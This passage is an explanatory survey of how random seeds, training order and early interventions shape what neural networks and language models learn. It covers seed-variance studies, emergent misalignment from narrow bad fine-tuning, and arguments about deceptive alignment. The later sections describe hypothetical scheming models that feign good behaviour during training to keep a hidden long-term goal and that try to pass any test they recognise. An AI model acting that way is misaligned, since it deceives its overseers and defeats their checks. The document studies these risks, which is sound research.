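McCoy and colleagues suspected that their copies would have differed even more if each had gone through its own pre-training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of pre-training seeds by comparing ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All runs used the same text, but the seed changed the initial weights and how documents were combined into batches.

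At each size, accuracy on standard question sets was similar across seeds. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, and only those two runs had sudden spikes in the loss. Their deviation looks more like the result of unstable training than a second, equally good solution.

Runs with similar scores often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. For a question with four options that the models choose equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. However, these models are small, and many of their answers may be little better than guesses.

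The suite also included gender bias tests, which come closer to measuring values. The results varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the ten runs at each size to compare the probabilities that models assign to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For each pair of runs, it averaged the KL divergence between their predictions over 4,662 positions in ordinary text. A smaller KL divergence means more similar predictions.

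The runs went through four phases. Until about step 16, all of them assigned nearly equal probability to every token. They then became more alike as they learned how common each token is, up to about step 256. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply as each began to use context in its own way, although the loss kept falling. After that they slowly became more alike again. The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The runs converged more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words, nouns and verbs.

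This is evidence that larger models trained on the same text come to predict it similarly. It is little evidence about their goals, because a rare but important difference can have almost no effect on an average over ordinary text. Suppose two models agree everywhere except in one context in 10,000, where one gives an action 99% probability and the other gives it 1%, with the rest on a single alternative. The divergence in that context is 4.5, but it adds only 0.00045 to the average. A random sample of 4,662 positions would include no such contexts 63% of the time.

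Pre-training results can vary more on other measures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Substantial differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights varied. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, were fairly stable.

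### When runs diverge

The sharp divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues observed began after 0.2% of training and ended after 1.4%. Kwok and colleagues found a similarly early period of sensitivity in image classifiers. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and continued training both with the same data order and the same random draws. Any later difference therefore came from that one change.

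To compare the finished networks, they measured the loss barrier between them. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and L is the training loss, the barrier is the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. It measures how far the loss rises above a straight-line average as one set of weights turns into the other. A large barrier means that a ridge lies on the straight path between the networks.

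A tiny change at the start of training led to large barriers, but the same change made 0.5% of the way through led to much smaller ones. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights led to any barrier.

The barriers did not seem to come from parameter symmetries, because they stayed just as high after Kwok and colleagues reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other as closely as they could. The networks' internal activity also differed more when the barriers were higher. These measurements suggest that the networks learned different functions, but they don't show how the networks would behave off-distribution.

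The timing agrees with the pitchfork calculation, in which early kicks have the most influence, but the growth of the difference does not. A small difference should grow exponentially near an unstable equilibrium with a constant growth rate, and neither the distance between the weights nor the barriers grew exponentially.

Pre-trained networks were generally far more stable during fine-tuning than networks that started with random weights were during ordinary training. But more pre-training sometimes made them less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT that had been pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. Experiments on mathematics problems with OLMo, a more recent language model, also showed that longer pre-training could reduce stability.

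*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, which at first seems to suggest the opposite, tested how the overall size of an image classifier's initial weights affected its final accuracy. With plain stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fitted its training data. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this gap. The gap was only 4.3 points with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and it disappeared with well-tuned gradient descent that included weight decay and a higher learning rate.

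But each of these accuracies is an average over ten seeds, so the experiment tests whether the scale of the initial weights still affects the network after training, not whether the particular random draw does. The draw can have a lasting effect even if the scale doesn't, as in the two-weight network, where the solution depends on the sign of the initial weights' sum but not on their size. Training methods that erase the effect of scale could therefore still leave an arbitrary choice between solutions.

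### Two clusters or one broad spread

A wide range of outcomes does not by itself show that training has several attractors. Suppose a test measures how often each model follows one rule rather than another. The standard deviation is 29 points if the scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but also if half the models score 21% and half score 79%. As with the maze agents, an even spread could come from equally good mixtures, whereas a gap in the middle suggests that mixed solutions are unstable.

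*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found such clusters in small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. A model could follow the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Or it could follow the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English and moves the main auxiliary, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules.

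The training data also included statements that the models only had to copy, and these affected which rule the models learned. When no copied statement had a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupting the main sentence, none of the 50 seeds produced the hierarchical rule. The models strongly favoured that rule when all the copied statements had such a clause. In both cases, every model was 100% accurate on ordinary test questions.

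With a mixture of statements, the outcome depended on the seed. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps on questions that separate the rules. In some runs the accuracy kept rising and falling, while in others it settled. Every run that settled ended near 0% or 100%, which means it applied one rule consistently. The data changed the odds of adopting each rule, but when 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule and the rest the hierarchical one, some of the runs that settled adopted one rule and some the other.

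Selecting only the stable runs makes the clusters look cleaner, since many of the unstable runs ended between them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed all their runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, with 80 seeds for each setting. When 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models formed one group with accuracy around 70%. Six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but they did not all apply the same one, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

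Accuracy can exaggerate a split. If a model gives the hierarchical answer 51% probability and always outputs the likelier answer, it counts as fully hierarchical, while a model at 49% counts as fully linear. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the models' loss on the test questions, which changes smoothly with the probabilities, and still found two clusters. The split was statistically significant under Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. The distribution of training loss across seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

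Clusters can also arise when some runs have not finished learning. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a pre-trained language model, and trained it on news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were multiple-choice questions, versions with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One almost never gave a valid answer, and the other scored at least as well as chance. All versions with 1.5 billion weights scored around or above chance. The split disappeared in the larger model probably because it had come from some runs failing to learn something useful, not from their learning a rival rule.

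In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that timing matters. They used the same family of models as van der Wal and colleagues and tested whether each could continue a repeated sequence. The skill appeared suddenly, at a different time for each seed. All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million weights learned it, but some smaller models still lacked it at the end of training.

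Suppose that every run eventually learns a skill, and that the waiting time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100,000 steps. After 143,000 steps, the length of these runs, 24% of runs would still lack the skill. The scores would form two clusters even though training has only one final outcome. Doubling the length of training would shrink the lower cluster to 6% of runs. If the clusters came from competing attractors, both would remain after longer training.

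In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested this on the 100 copies of BERT from McCoy and colleagues. They measured the loss barriers among the five copies that did best on sentences with shared words and the five that did worst. Copies within each group were mostly well connected, but barriers separated the groups. The weights fell into two clusters, even though the accuracies had looked like one broad spread. Although Juneja and colleagues identified the clusters using only the loss on ordinary examples, cluster membership helped predict how a copy would handle the unusual ones.

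They also tracked copies of BERT being trained to recognize duplicate questions. Copies near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those near its centre became more firmly separated as training continued. This is the best evidence here for competing basins, because it shows that runs stay apart during training as well as at the end.

The barriers lie on straight lines between the clusters, so a curved path with low loss could still connect them, although ordinary training may never follow it. The two clusters also differed somewhat in their accuracy on ordinary examples, so the solutions were not exactly equivalent. The seed set both the final layer's initial weights and the data order, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two determined the cluster a copy ended up in.

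### Values, refusals and misalignment

A model's rule for forming questions is only loosely similar to a goal. Biases and values are more similar, but studies of them usually use only a few seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different seeds, and measured cognitive biases like those of people. Some biases were consistent across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores on a test of general knowledge varied less.

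In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), fine-tuning that targeted the style of a model's answers also changed how often it gave stereotyped answers. The rate rose with all three seeds, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, but only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Three runs that go the same way are weak evidence that the direction is fixed. If each run had an even chance of going either way, all three would still match a quarter of the time. If one direction had an 80% chance, they would match 52% of the time.

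*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that political preferences were fairly stable across seeds. The study trained three language models further, using five training sequences, eleven data mixtures and three seeds, and scored their agreement with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. This variation was lowest for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers. Reinforcement learning with GRPO may add variation because the model samples its own answers during training. But the study reran every stage with each new seed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the seed only for reinforcement learning.

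*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that models with the same training can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so models with similar overall refusal rates may still refuse different requests.

The best-known case of a large change in a model's apparent values is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Several results suggest that this change is fairly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data at least as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also predicted how badly a model would answer particular questions from its internal activity on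 those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. If these results hold generally, much of the outcome depends on the model before fine-tuning, and less on chance during it.

Fine-tuning on different bad examples can also lead to similar results. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. Compared with the original model, all three shifted by similar amounts towards a fixed set of misaligned answers. Those answers came from the medical model, so the comparison could not reveal forms of misalignment that only the other two had.

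*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models and thirteen harmful datasets on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour could be misaligned in different ways. To establish that two seeds lead to the same values, researchers would have to compare each kind of behaviour as well as the overall rate.

Convergence also appears between models from different families. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must choose at random. As training turned the models into assistants, their choices concentrated on a few answers, and one family's early preferences helped predict another's later ones. The match could come from similar training text, since popular answers are likely to be common in any large collection. It can't come from shared initial weights, because the families were pre-trained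 separately. These preferences are minor, though, and the values that determine what a model does with power or money may not converge in the same way.

### What copies of one model can show

The evidence on emergent misalignment is also limited to updates from a common starting point. Earlier work found that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets changed along nearly the same direction in their internal activity, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all of those models were fine-tuned from the same released model.

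If pre-training picked one of two goals at random and fine-tuning nearly always preserved it, a hundred fine-tuned copies of one model would agree almost perfectly. A hundred fine-tuned copies of a second model, pre-trained on the same data with a different seed, would agree just as closely with each other, but they might have the other goal. Each set of a hundred therefore counts as one observation when testing whether pre-training picks the goal at random.

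Disagreement between the 100 copies of BERT is easier to interpret because they shared their pre-training. Their differences must therefore have arisen during fine-tuning. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, likewise found that fine-tuning seeds significantly affected both language models' overall scores and the consistency of their individual answers.

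Researchers can compare the effects of randomness in each training stage by pre-training several models with different seeds and fine-tuning each one several times. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that earlier work of this kind found that changing the pre-training seed added less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. This is some evidence that pre-training doesn't produce large chance differences between models, but it concerns only answers to ordinary tasks. The same design could test values, and researchers could add reinforcement learning as a third stage by repeating it from a fixed fine-tuned model.

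### The largest repeated runs

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), appears to report the largest published set of repeated pre-training runs. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, with the data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. The standard deviation of the final scores was 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag, 0.87 on a set of difficult science questions, and about 2 on two much smaller tests, where a few answers visibly change the score.

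More recent work has used fewer seeds or smaller models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with 3 billion weights using three seeds for each of two methods. For every category of downstream task, the difference between the methods had the same sign in all three seeds, but on a grammar test it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration and notes that other recent pre-training studies do the same because repeated runs cost too much.

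Fine-tuning experiments have used larger models, such as the Korean model with 27 billion weights, which was fine-tuned with three seeds. But the runs in each experiment start from the same pre-trained model, so they can't replace repeated pre-training. Madaan and colleagues tested their ten models on knowledge, reasoning and programming, not values or goals. Van der Wal and colleagues note that these models are not publicly available, so outside researchers can't check whether models with such similar scores would also make similar choices when their training data left the choice open.

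## Path dependence and steering the choice early

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Goals that are equivalent in training are a problem for alignment because accident may do more than the designers to determine which one a system acquires. But if small accidents early in training can determine the goal, designers may be able to determine it themselves with a small push at the same stage.

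### What path dependence would mean in practice

Alignment researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of how training went. They split it into separate questions, because a training process could be path-dependent in one respect and not in another. The table lists five of these questions.

| Question | What a "yes" would mean |
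|---|---|
| Do runs with different seeds behave differently? | One trained model is a poor guide to the next |
| Do the outcomes form distinct clusters? | Developers need to find out which of a few kinds of model they have |
| Does a run stay in its cluster as training continues? | Weak corrections fade, but a strong enough one lasts |
| Does the model's state midway predict its final behaviour? | Developers can abandon a bad run early |
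| Do early interventions change the final behaviour? | Developers can correct a model while it is still weak |

If most of the answers are yes, early checks and corrections are worth the effort, but results are harder to reproduce. A laboratory that copies another's training recipe with slightly different code might get a model with a different goal. If most of the answers are no, a model that passes an early check may still change completely, and early corrections do not last. But laboratories with similar methods get similar models, and researchers can predict the result without following each run.

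The answers differ between training processes. The two clusters of fine-tuned BERT copies mostly stayed apart, but one of Liao and Liang's transformers reversed its preference long after learning the task.

### Why agreement between seeds doesn't rule out steering

Developers may be able to change a model's goal even if a hundred seeds all lead to it, as a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's proposal explained. Suppose that only one random initialization in 10¹⁵ leads to a different goal. Nobody would find it by trying seeds. But picking out a one-in-10¹⁵ outcome takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, and a simple change to training can easily provide that much selection.

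The commenter's example was a small network that learned to classify toy data. Ordinary training led to one boundary between the classes. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights for the first 100 or so steps, then removing it, led to a different boundary, which lasted at least 5,000 more steps of ordinary training.

The imperfect pitchfork behaves the same way. With r = 1, a bias of h = 0.1 and starting points spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, fewer than one run in 10²³ ends on the negative branch. Moving the starting points to around −0.2 sends practically every run to that branch.

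Another commenter would not call this path dependence, because the random variation that normally occurs in training hardly affects the outcome. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but researchers can measure the effect of chance by rerunning training with new seeds, whereas they can test whether a goal can be steered only by deliberately changing the training. So agreement between seeds at one laboratory doesn't guarantee that a second laboratory, with a slightly different training recipe, would get the same goal.

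### The argument about deceptive models

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, applied the distinction between high and low path dependence to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has its own long-term goal and behaves well in training so that training won't change that goal. It behaves the same in training as an aligned model, so something other than the training data must determine which of the two models training produces. Hubinger argued that the deceptive model is more likely whether path dependence is high or low.

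Suppose path dependence is high. Early in training, the model pursues rough proxies for the intended goal while it learns about the world. If the proxies became perfect before the model understood that it was in training, it would be aligned, and nothing would push it to change. Hubinger considers this order unlikely, because perfecting a nearly correct proxy adds little reward, while understanding the world better adds a lot. So the model learns what its trainers want while still pursuing something slightly different.

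Training can then close the gap in two ways. It can make the model care about what the trainers want, but this takes many small corrections, since any error in the model's idea of what they want lowers its reward. Or it can extend the model's existing proxy goal indefinitely into the future. A model whose goal is to have gold coins for all time can infer that it should please its trainers now and collect coins later. Hubinger considers the second route shorter. After that, nearly any long-term goal would earn the same reward, so training no longer corrects whichever proxy the model happened to have.

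In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) doubts that gradient descent can easily take the shorter route, because it moves in small steps and each step has to raise the reward. Wanting coins for slightly longer than before may earn no extra reward, and then the gradient doesn't point towards wanting them forever. Carlsmith doesn't rule out a gradual route, but nobody has shown that one exists.

If path dependence is low, the order of events doesn't matter, and the outcome depends on what kind of solution training favours overall. Hubinger compared aligned and deceptive models on simplicity and speed. An aligned model has to contain a specification of the intended goal, or a reliable pointer to it, whereas a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. The deceptive model is slower, because it must also work out that it should act as if it were aligned. Hubinger expected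 simplicity to matter more, since the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to generalize badly.

In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk objected that a deceptive model also needs an accurate idea of the training objective in order to pretend to pursue it. An aligned model could use the same idea as its goal, so it need not be more complex than the deceptive one. Hubinger's rough estimate of the chance of deceptive models was 80% if reinforcement learning in complex environments is the first route to transformative AI, and 30% if language modelling is.

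### Does it help to count goals?

Part of the case for expecting deception is a counting argument. A model could pretend to cooperate for the sake of paperclips, staples or almost anything else, while few goals make a model behave well for the right reasons. So there are more possible deceptive models, which Carlsmith calls schemers, than non-schemers that earn high reward.

Carlsmith rejects the inference that training will probably produce a schemer because there are many possible scheming goals. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he ate. Even a huge imbalance may not matter. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step could halve the options, 100 steps would be enough to offset the difference. Carlsmith still thinks the many ways to become a schemer are a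 reason to take the possibility seriously until someone shows that training avoids it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the weaker version too. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others, yet the network generalized. Networks that fit their training data and fail everywhere else do exist, often close to the ones training finds, but researchers had to deliberately reward failure to produce them.

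Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely unless there is a reason to think otherwise. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. A count of goals similarly depends on how one describes them. *counting arguments in ai safety* still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the description is from how training works.

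The probability that a trained network ends up with a particular goal depends on the size of that goal's basin of attraction under the actual distribution of starting points. The number of goals doesn't determine this probability. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, four cues fitted the labels perfectly. If each had been equally likely to win, colour would have won about a quarter of the runs, but it won practically all of them.

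Evidence that training favours some functions doesn't show that it favours the intended goal. A strong preference for rules that generalize excludes memorization, but "go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" both generalize, and the maze agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments mostly adopted the unintended one.

Neither side has measured whether random differences between runs are large enough for chance to decide whether a model schemes. Nearly every seed should produce a deceptive model if Hubinger is right that training strongly favours them, and almost none should if Belrose and Pope are right that training strongly disfavours them. On Hubinger's view, chance would decide only the content of the model's goal. Seeds would agree in either case, so repeating a run with new seeds can't settle the dispute without a way to tell schemers from other models.

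### Training data that separates the goals

The most direct way to remove an arbitrary choice between goals is to give agents different rewards for pursuing each one. In the video game with the coin at the right-hand end, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to stop agents from ignoring the coin and running right.

However, a small share of separating examples can take a long time to work. In the three-layer model of two competing features, suppose feature 1 is the intended one and feature 2 has the 20% head start. In 1% of the examples the features have opposite signs, and the correct output follows feature 1. The model still learns feature 2 first, after about 28 units of time, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. The remaining error strengthens feature 1, which catches up roughly 130 units later. If only 0.1% of the examples separate the features,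 the wait is about 1,400 units. The loss is only 0.002 for most of that time, so a developer could easily stop training too soon. With a weight decay of 0.02, feature 1 would shrink during the wait instead of growing, so even the 1% of separating examples would never reverse the choice.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general result of this kind. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If situations that separate the goals make up no more than a fraction ε of training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet this threshold.

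The proposed remedy is to train on situations where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. For example, if a mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, an adversary that searches for high regret will move the cheese elsewhere. The designer doesn't need to know in advance that "go to the corner" is the rival goal. In grid-world experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though they didn't always avoid it.

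This method works only if the designer can create the separating situations before deployment and the reward is correct in them. A simulator can move cheese around a maze, but it may not be able to offer a model a convincing chance to seize power. If the reward is wrong in these unusual situations, the search will find them and train the agent on the mistake.

Even data that separate the goals may not be enough. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, warn that a learner can prefer a simple, misaligned solution to a more accurate, complex one. In Bayesian inference, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the smallest value of

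nℓ + λ ln n,

where n is the number of examples, ℓ the average loss and λ a measure of complexity. If the aligned solution has a loss lower by 0.001 but a complexity higher by 10, it becomes the preferred one only beyond about 117,000 examples. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so the figure illustrates the trade-off and doesn't predict how much data a real model would need.

### A push before the model commits

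Where the goals must earn equal reward, developers can instead try to bias which one the model learns. Near a branch point, a consistent push only needs to outweigh the random differences between runs. But developers have to know which direction to push, and when training could still lead to any of the goals.

Carlsmith considers training a model against long-term, power-seeking goals before it understands that it is in training. Until then, a model with such a goal would simply pursue it, so training could correct the goal. The main obstacle is that developers may not think of all the goals they need to train against. They also may not know when the model begins to understand its situation. A model that has read much of the internet may be close to that point before this training starts. A harmful goal could also form later.

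OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested early steering on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. After pre-training, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, another on as many about systems that chose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy scored best and the second worst, as expected. The first two scored about the same in more realistic conversations, and the three averages did not differ significantly on agentic tasks.

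The push therefore had little effect where it mattered most. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to a model, and that using other documents or starting earlier might work better.

But an earlier start isn't always better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared different times for introducing safety data. Starting midway through pre-training gave the safest behaviour in ordinary use, while starting early made models easier to steer with a method that checks for safety as they generate text.

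### The order of training stages

Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their early goals through later training, so developers might steer a model by choosing what it learns first. Recent experiments on language models confirm that training order can matter, but also show that its effects are hard to predict.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two branches of a model with 1 billion weights. The branches differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pre-training, which were either general web text or safety data. That is about 1% of the 49 billion tokens the model had already been trained on. After identical fine-tuning, the branches matched on refusals, instruction following and capability. Across three seeds, identical further training then weakened the two branches' refusals by different amounts. The standard checks had therefore not detected a difference left by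 late pre-training. The effect weakened as the final window became a smaller share of training, so it may be small in models trained on trillions of tokens.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that models with the same accuracy after different training stages responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning. One reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so an earlier stage also changes the data used in reinforcement learning.

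*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that a temporary training setting can have lasting effects. In direct preference optimization, a parameter β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 scored +0.29 on a measure of logic, while models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12. The first group scored higher in all five seeds. But the second group also trained for twice as long, so separating the effect of starting at 0.02 from that of the extra training would require a comparison with 400 steps at 0.01.

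*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) tested the effect of order by training models on exactly the same examples in two blocks, in either order. For one pair of datasets, putting the more helpful one last raised accuracy on the target task by 7.75 percentage points over shuffling the two together. How much each dataset helped with the task did not, in general, predict the effect of order. With three seeds for each order, the experiments could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 2 points.

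None of these studies used the order of stages to choose between two training-equivalent goals. A developer who wanted to do this would first have to test which order favours the intended goal, and the result might not hold for a larger model.

### Training several seeds and choosing one

If chance decides which goal a model acquires, developers can train several models and keep one that acquired the intended goal. Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, notes that this filtering needs variety among the models, since otherwise they may all fail. If half of all runs acquire the intended goal, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one such model. If only one run in 512 does, developers need about 1,200 runs for a 90% chance.

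Kirk expected fine-tuning to supply this variety for large language models, because their pre-training usually stops long before they have learned all they can from the data. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often had loss barriers between them, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model pre-trained for much longer, did not. Kwok and colleagues later found that more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, which complicates Kirk's prediction.

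Repeating only fine-tuning is affordable, but it can't help if pre-training has already fixed the goal. Developers also need a test that distinguishes between the goals. If they don't know that colour and shape were confounded in training, they have no reason to test a yellow gem against a red line, and they may choose between the models based on an irrelevant difference in score. A deceptive model is even harder to filter out, because it would try to pass any test it recognized.
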